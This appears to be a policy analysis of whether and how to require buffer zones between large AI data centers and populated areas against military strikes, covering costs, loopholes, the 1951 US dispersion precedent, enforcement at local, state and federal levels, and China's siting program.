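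A remote site may not take longer to build. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives construction times from just over a year to about 3.6 years. SpaceXAI built Colossus 1 in four months by reusing a factory in Memphis and bringing in mobile gas generators, while the wait for grid power in places such as Virginia can exceed five years, according to the project tracker Cleanview. An empty factory is easier to find near a city, but a company that brings its own generators can also avoid the wait for grid power at a remote site.

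Meta's site shows how relying on new power plants can delay a data center. The utility Entergy is building three gas plants for it at a cost of $3 billion. Epoch does not expect the computers to run until two of the plants are ready at the end of 2028, more than two years after Meta finished the first buildings. The wait probably has more to do with the site's power demand than its location, since 2 gigawatts would be hard to supply almost anywhere.

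### Training and serving users

A training cluster can be far from the people who will use the finished model because its chips mostly exchange data with one another, though the chips themselves have to be close together. Distance matters more when the model is answering users, who notice the delay. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that serving users from nearby also saves on network costs.

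The distances in these rules would add little delay for users. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in glass fiber, so 50 extra miles (80 kilometers) add 0.8 milliseconds to a round trip, which few users would notice. Moving a data center 2,000 kilometers farther away adds 20 milliseconds, which could matter for a voice assistant or a trading system. A company could easily serve a city from outside the one-kilometer buffer, and usually from 50 miles away. Serving it would be harder if a small, crowded country had no site that met the 20-mile rule and the company had to build abroad.

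### How likely must an attack be?

Even if the regulator can't predict whether an enemy will attack, it can work out how likely an attack would have to be for the protection to be worth buying.

Suppose a strike on a suburban data center would kill 50 neighbors, a pessimistic assumption given that no deaths among neighbors are known from the March 2026 strikes in the Gulf. At $13 million per life, roughly the value US transport regulators use, avoiding those deaths is worth $650 million. If the company can find empty land nearby and needs only the $10 million of easements, the buffer is worth its cost when the chance of a strike over the site's life exceeds

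$10 million / $650 million = 1.5 percent

A threshold of 1.5 percent looks low for a data center in the Gulf after 2026. Nobody knows whether it is low for one in Ohio, but the sum at stake is small. Buying out 240 homes around a site like Abilene at $250,000 each would add $60 million to the cost and raise the threshold to about 11 percent. Moving the site 50 miles would cost $820 million even without a delay, so on these figures the move would not be worthwhile even if an attack were certain.

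A nuclear attack would change the calculation, but then even a 20-mile circle might be too small.

### Splitting a site to stay under the limit

A company could avoid the rule by dividing an 824-megawatt project into three sites of about 275 megawatts and connecting them with fiber. Companies already build in clusters for other reasons. OpenAI's second Texas site, planned for 1,400 megawatts, is 20 kilometers from the one in Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026). Globaïa's copy lists Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin sites, hundreds of miles apart, under a single networked project.

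Splitting a project into smaller sites would not always defeat the rule's purpose. Each site would be a less valuable target, and an enemy would need to hit several of them to stop the project. But if a project were split among three suburban sites, three neighborhoods would be exposed instead of one.

The regulator could count linked sites together, but many ordinary data centers have fast connections to others, so the regulator would need to know which ones were working on the same training run. Lowering the threshold to 100 megawatts would be simpler. The same project would then have to be split across at least nine sites to avoid the rule, each with its own staff, power connection and permits. But the rule would also cover many data centers that nobody is likely to attack, including Google's in Bristow.

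### A list of targets

A register of covered data centers would show an enemy where to aim, though Epoch already publishes the locations, power and construction history of the largest sites. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily find undeclared ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used satellite images to check sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, and found that official timelines and company announcements were not always reliable.

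The objection is stronger for less famous sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its public records covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026. A complete official list could therefore reveal new information, especially if the applications showed which building held the cooling pumps or who used the computers. The regulator could publish only the site's boundary and the test result, and keep the drawings confidential. Neighbors need the boundary anyway to know whether they live inside the buffer.

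### Would empty land invite an attack?

An enemy might attack a remote data center more readily because fewer bystanders would die. That would put the staff, whom the buffer does not protect, in more danger.

Suppose a strike would kill 40 workers wherever the data center stood, and 50 neighbors as well if it stood in a suburb. With a 1 percent chance of attack, the suburban site has an expected toll of 0.9 deaths. At a remote site, the expected toll reaches the same level when the chance of attack is

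0.9 / 40 = 2.25 percent

If remoteness more than doubles the chance of an attack, the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented. Nobody knows whether remoteness raises the chance that much. The usual reply, that using neighbors as a shield is wrong, is a good one, but it does not address the danger to workers. A rule that moves the data center away from homes should therefore also require shelters for the staff and enough warning for them to get inside.

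### Hardening and air defense

A government could instead spend the money on protecting the data center. Reinforced buildings and air defenses would help protect the staff and keep services running, which empty land cannot do. Brookings warns that such measures are costly and may not reliably stop a long series of cheap drone attacks. The drones could also hit the power supply instead.

Burying the data center would cost far more. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars and that construction would take three to five times as long as usual. The first building at Abilene took about 16 months from land clearing to operation, so an underground version might take about four to seven years. By then its chips could be several generations out of date.

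Cheaper hardening compares better with distance. Strengthening the 1,300 homes around the Manassas campus at $20,000 each (France's tax credit covers €20,000) would cost $26 million, about a thirtieth of the price of buying them. Stronger windows would protect many people from flying glass, but not from a warhead that landed on their street. Many owners might never have the work done, as in France. Where houses already surround a site, strengthening them may still be the best protection available at a reasonable price. For a new site, buying easements on empty land costs less and protects people without any work on their homes.

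## Who could enforce a siting rule for AI data centers?

The closest precedent for keeping facilities away from cities is an American policy that tried to move factories away from likely bombing targets without ordering any company to move. On August 10, 1951, two years after the first Soviet atomic test, Truman's *Statement of Policy on Industrial Dispersion* (1951) directed federal agencies to favor new plants outside crowded industrial areas.

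The policy worked through benefits that companies already wanted. As far as practicable, agencies were to reserve scarce building materials, emergency loans and "certificates of necessity" for plants that met dispersal standards. The military was also to use dispersed plants as much as it could when awarding contracts.

A certificate of necessity let a company deduct the cost of a plant from its taxable income over five years instead of over the plant's much longer useful life. For a $100 million plant that would otherwise take 25 years to write off, the faster deduction was worth about $15 million, assuming a tax rate of 50 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent. A company that preferred a city site could still turn down this large benefit.

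In *War against the Center*, a history of the policy, Galison writes that the standard called for sites 10 to 20 miles from any densely populated or highly industrialized part of a city. Sites behind rugged terrain could be closer. The official in charge of mobilization defended the distance by citing an expert who had helped bomb German industry.

A 1952 guidebook turned the standard into a population test. Local planners moved a circle across a census map and marked every place where it enclosed 200,000 residents or 16,000 workers in important industries. New defense plants were to be built at least ten miles outside the marked zone, and companies sent in the map with their applications for the tax benefit.

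Galison describes the circle both as four miles across and as having a four-mile radius. The threshold is about 4,000 residents per square mile if four miles is the radius, and about 16,000 if it is the diameter. Both are far above the NRC's 500, so the test kept plants away from big cities but not from towns. The residents of a town of 100,000 could never have been enough on their own to create a zone.

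### Opposition and results

Much of the opposition was regional. When industrialists met officials in Washington that September, representatives from Alabama and Louisiana asked how the policy could bring them industry from the Northeast. Some members of Congress feared that it would move industry in this way. In *The President's News Conference* (Truman Library, 1951), Truman disowned an amendment to spread plants across the country. He said his program "does not tell any industry or individual where to locate" and asked only that new defense plants stand "a few miles apart", a much weaker requirement than the published standard.

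The dispute returned when the Senate added a clause on "geographical dispersal" to a Defense Production Act bill. Representative John Fogarty of Rhode Island refused to vote for the bill with that clause because a loose reading by federal agencies could ruin a city in his state. Congress eventually adopted such a clause, and a version remained in the act after a 2009 revision. The clause states a policy but gives no agency the power to refuse a site.

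By mid-June 1955, projects worth $30 billion had qualified for the tax benefit. This figure is weak evidence of success, because Galison does not say how many of the projects were dispersed or how many companies would have built outside the city anyway. Time's *Better Defense and Better Business*, from about the same date, reported that the Pentagon was "deeply worried" by how little industry had moved. Ptak (2015), a bookseller's blog, quotes a statement from a 1960 congressional hearing that "there is no active program of dispersion".

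Hydrogen bombs had also made the distance obsolete. By the cube-root rule for explosions, a ten-megaton bomb would produce nearly 5 psi ten miles away, about enough to destroy a typical house. A data center rule based on 2,000-pound warheads could become obsolete in the same way.

### Towns and counties

In late 2026, towns and counties, which zone private land, hold most of the power over where data centers go in the United States. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters had decided 47 local measures on data centers by November 4, and that 46 of the results favored tighter controls. In Ohio, four communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts and five others banned all data centers, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

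Counts of these restrictions vary with the definition. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) reports that more than 100 local governments had bans or restrictions by August. S&P Global cites a July count of 54 local moratoria, or temporary bans.

Voters worry about electricity, water, noise and emissions, which have little to do with enemy attack. The law firm Perkins Coie (2026) describes moratoria as study periods of 45 days to a year, during which planners write rules on matters such as generator noise, substations and setbacks.

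The nearest thing to a buffer in local law is a setback, a minimum distance between a building and its neighbors or property line. A Missouri bill would require a 500-foot setback, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*. The June 2026 version of the North Carolina General Assembly's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2025) would require a noise study of homes and schools within 500 feet of the site's boundary. Five hundred feet is 152 meters, less than half the military's minimum distance for fragments.

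In most states, a county could add a one-kilometer separation distance to its zoning ordinance without waiting for a state or federal law. The county would have to explain why it was planning for missile strikes, but protecting residents from explosions is an ordinary purpose of zoning.

Rules made for other reasons can also push data centers closer to people. The Missouri bill would keep the largest data centers off farmland and at least ten miles from certain recreational land. Developers would then have to look for sites in industrial districts, which are often near towns.

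Local bans don't reliably push data centers into less populated areas. A developer turned away by one council goes to another that wants the tax revenue, regardless of how many people live there. Some of the Ohio bans came from small towns such as Upper Sandusky. In Box Elder County, Utah, commissioners unanimously advanced a 40,000-acre project despite local protests, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. A site that size could easily hold a one-kilometer buffer inside its fence, but the commissioners advanced the project for economic benefits and national security, not for the safety of neighbors.

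A county would struggle to apply the 20-mile rule. The circle is larger than many counties, so growth in a neighboring county could push the site over the limit.

### States

A state can decide how much control its local governments have over data centers. West Virginia forbids its counties to limit data centers "in any way", and its legislature gave competition with China as one reason. Pennsylvania, by contrast, has made local consent a condition of state permits.

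New York has come closest to a statewide check on data centers. In July 2026 its governor paused environmental permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more until the state finishes a study of their effects. The governor expects the study to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline. The study covers the grid, water, air quality and host communities. Officials could perhaps consider how many people are nearby when they study host communities, but setting a fixed distance would probably require a regulation or a new law.

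A siting board would be better placed to enforce the rule, because it can refuse a location before construction begins. A North Dakota bill would have extended the state's site certificates for power plants and transmission lines to data centers. South Carolina's legislature has considered requiring every data center to get a certificate from the state's utility regulator before it opens. Vermont's legislature passed a bill in 2026 to have the state's land-use board review data centers, according to NCEL, a network of environmental legislators. NCEL also lists a Virginia law enacted that year that requires site assessments but leaves approval to local governments.

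States could also copy the 1951 policy. Thirty-eight of them offer tax incentives for data centers. If a company buys $20 billion of equipment in a state with a 6 percent sales tax, an exemption saves it $1.2 billion. That is more than the $820 million it would cost to move an Abilene-sized project 50 miles, if the move caused no delay. A legislature that limited the exemption to sites with an adequate buffer would give companies a strong reason to comply, unless another state offered the same exemption without conditions.

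The federal government has less to offer through the tax code than it did in 1951, because since 2025 companies have been able to deduct the full cost of most new equipment, including chips, in the first year, wherever they put it. Congress would have to change the law to make the deduction depend on a data center's distance from populated areas.

### Control of the grid

A data center that needs hundreds of megawatts usually has to connect to the high-voltage grid, so that connection seems a natural point at which to apply a federal siting test. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission. On June 18, 2026, it ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or change their rules for large electricity users.

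But the commission left the choice of location to the states, which will continue to regulate "any siting decisions and construction" for these projects, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026) reports that in October FERC rejected most of a plan by PJM, the largest regional operator, partly because it intruded on state jurisdiction. That plan concerned cutting power to large users without matching new generation, which is much closer to FERC's usual work than the number of homes near a data center.

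Offering remote sites faster connections may be a milder alternative, but it could be challenged under federal law, which forbids grid operators to discriminate unduly between customers. A city data center could argue that the number of people living nearby doesn't affect the cost of serving it. Grid operators are already rewriting their connection procedures. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that PJM proposed in November to study new users and new power plants together in a one-year review.

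A rule enforced only at the grid connection would encourage developers to build more gas turbines, because a company that generates all its own power could avoid the rule.

A few states have broader control over grid connections. Some state energy commissions can decide where large users connect, and Texas has stopped connecting new data centers while it audits its grid.

### Federal land and defense contracts

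The federal government has the most freedom to set a siting rule on land it leases out. In July 2025, the Department of Energy selected four of its own sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky, and Savannah River in South Carolina. The department can make a buffer a condition of the lease. If the tenant violates that condition, the department can refuse to renew the lease or to allow an expansion.

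These sites are also large. Savannah River covers about 310 square miles, and the government still owns the land around any building it leases out, so nobody else can build homes there. An active air base would be a worse choice, because the data center would be next to a military objective.

The Pentagon could also change its purchasing rules to buy computing only from sites that meet the one-kilometer rule. This would match the government's duty under Article 58 fairly well, since military work is what makes a data center a military objective. It would do much less for city avoidance, because a company could put its military customers in one remote building and keep its largest training cluster in a suburb.

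Federal review or licensing of AI models covers what a model can do, not the buildings where a company trains and runs it, which may be in different places. An agency could in theory refuse to approve a model trained too close to a city, but by then the company would already have built the data center.

| Power | Could it carry a population test without a new statute? | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
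| Local zoning | Yes, in most states | Projects in counties that want them |
| State environmental permits | Perhaps, as one factor in a review | Other states |
| State siting boards | Only where they already cover data centers | Other states |
| State tax incentives | Usually no | Companies that give up the incentive |
| Federal grid rules | No | Sites with their own power |
| Federal leases | Yes | Private land |
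| Defense contracts | Yes, through purchasing rules | Data centers without military work |
| Licensing of AI models | No | The building itself |

### One gate for reactors

A nuclear power reactor needs a federal license anywhere in the United States, regardless of who buys its electricity. The New Jersey utility that gave up its site at Burlington therefore could not have run a reactor there just by getting a local council's approval or building its own power line.

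No agency has the power to enforce a siting rule for AI data centers. Zoning is the closest existing tool for enforcing the one-kilometer rule, but thousands of local governments would have to adopt the rule. The federal government could apply one standard across the country through its land leases and defense contracts, but only to companies that want the land or the business.

Congress could require a federal permit for any data center above 300 megawatts, so that one authority reviewed them all. Members have introduced moratorium bills in both chambers, so federal control over construction has some support. However, the administration's policy framework calls for building AI infrastructure faster. The federal government has the strongest security reasons to care about how far data centers are from population centers, but it also has a security argument against letting a distance rule delay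 construction.

A state that adopted its own rule might worry about federal retaliation. Under a December 2025 executive order, federal legislation overriding state AI laws should spare state data center laws. According to The Regulatory Review, the order also directed agencies to look for funding they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws", with no exception for data centers.

### Expansions, small sites and new neighbors

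New restrictions usually exempt existing projects and agreements. Charlotte's 150-day moratorium does not affect projects already under way, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). FERC said its orders were not meant to disrupt agreements that large users had already negotiated. New York's pause is stricter because it also covers expansions with incomplete applications, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. Because so much planned capacity is already under construction, a rule that exempted approved projects would miss many of the largest sites of the next few years.

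The North Carolina bill shows how hard it is to close the gaps. It counts a campus or "array of interconnected facilities" as one data center, so a company could not avoid the 100-megawatt threshold by spreading its computers across several linked buildings. But it exempts expansions of less than 100 megawatts at approved sites. A company could add 297 megawatts through three 99-megawatt expansions without a new noise study, unless officials added them up. The draft rules avoid this more easily if the 10 percent allowance applies to the site's original size and a company can use it only once.

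A regulator would also need to know how much power each site uses. The federal government was planning a mandatory national survey of both grid electricity and on-site generation, according to Nixon Peabody's *Data Center Site Selection Strategy Update* (2026). The survey would make it harder to conceal a large site by powering it with its own turbines, but it would not show who is using the chips or which separate sites are training the same model.

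Local governments have an advantage over the NRC because the council that decides where a data center goes usually also decides where new homes go. It could adopt a single ordinance requiring a kilometer between data centers and homes, whichever was built first. Unlike an easement, the ordinance could be repealed after the next election. A county that depended on the data center for taxes might have good reason to keep the ordinance, but a landowner who could no longer sell to a housing developer would have equally good reason to fight it.

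### China's westward program

China's government has tried to influence the location of data centers on a much larger scale. Its "East Data, West Computing" program, approved in February 2022, set up eight national computing hubs containing ten data center clusters. Most users are in the east, which is short of land and electricity, while the west has cheap land, cooler weather and plenty of wind and solar power. The government also wants to bring investment to its poorer provinces. Protecting city residents from an attack is not among the program's main stated aims.

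The original targets were for efficiency. Data centers in the eastern clusters were to use no more than 1.25 units of electricity for every unit that reached their computers, and those in the western clusters were to use no more than 1.2. Companies were to fill at least 65 percent of the server racks. In 2023 the government added a target for the hubs to receive at least 60 percent of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025.

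China's National Data Administration reported that by mid-2024 the hubs had about 1.95 million racks, of which about 63 percent were full, just short of the target. This shows that the state could get companies to build where it wanted. It is poor evidence that data centers moved away from people, because four of the eight hubs are around Beijing, Shanghai, the cities of Guangdong, and Chengdu and Chongqing. These four handle work that needs a quick response.

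Even the western clusters can be close to cities. Huawei's Horinger data center is in one of them but probably fails the 20-mile rule because it is near Hohhot. The program sorts provinces by their supply of power and land, and a site can have plenty of both and still be on the edge of a city of millions.

Still, China's central government could impose a population test more easily than the US federal government could. It already approves the clusters and sets their targets, so it could make a minimum distance from homes a condition of approval. It would then depend on provincial and city officials to enforce that distance against projects that bring them investment.

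### Could two countries check each other?

The United States and China could also agree to keep their largest data centers away from cities. This would be easier to check than a limit on what kind of AI each side may train. An inspector would need to know where a building is, roughly how much power it uses and how many people live around it. Satellite images can show the building, its cooling equipment, its substation and the nearby homes. Most large sites take more than a year to build, so new images every month or two would usually reveal one before it opened. A converted factory is harder to spot, though turbines and cooling equipment outside would reveal it.

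Estimates of power would cause disputes near the threshold. Epoch AI's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4, so with a limit of 300 megawatts, the two governments could honestly disagree about any site estimated at 214 to 420 megawatts. They could exchange utility records for those sites, or choose a lower threshold and ignore small violations. Neither method would find a data center hidden underground with its own power supply, but such a site would be expensive, and a blast there would probably endanger neighbors less.

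Either government's reason for wanting the pledge is less clear, since each can protect its own residents by moving its own data centers, whatever the other does. The main advantage of a mutual pledge is that neither side could use a city as a shield. If American data centers stood in open country and Chinese ones stood among apartment blocks, China could strike with fewer civilian deaths than the United States could, so it might find it easier to threaten an attack.

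Equal exposure to attack would suit the kind of deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A government that expects to lead in AI may not want equal exposure, because it has more to lose from a strike than its rival does, and a pledge to use remote sites would remove one of the rival's reasons to hesitate. It might still choose remote sites to protect its people, but it would have little reason to promise to keep doing so.
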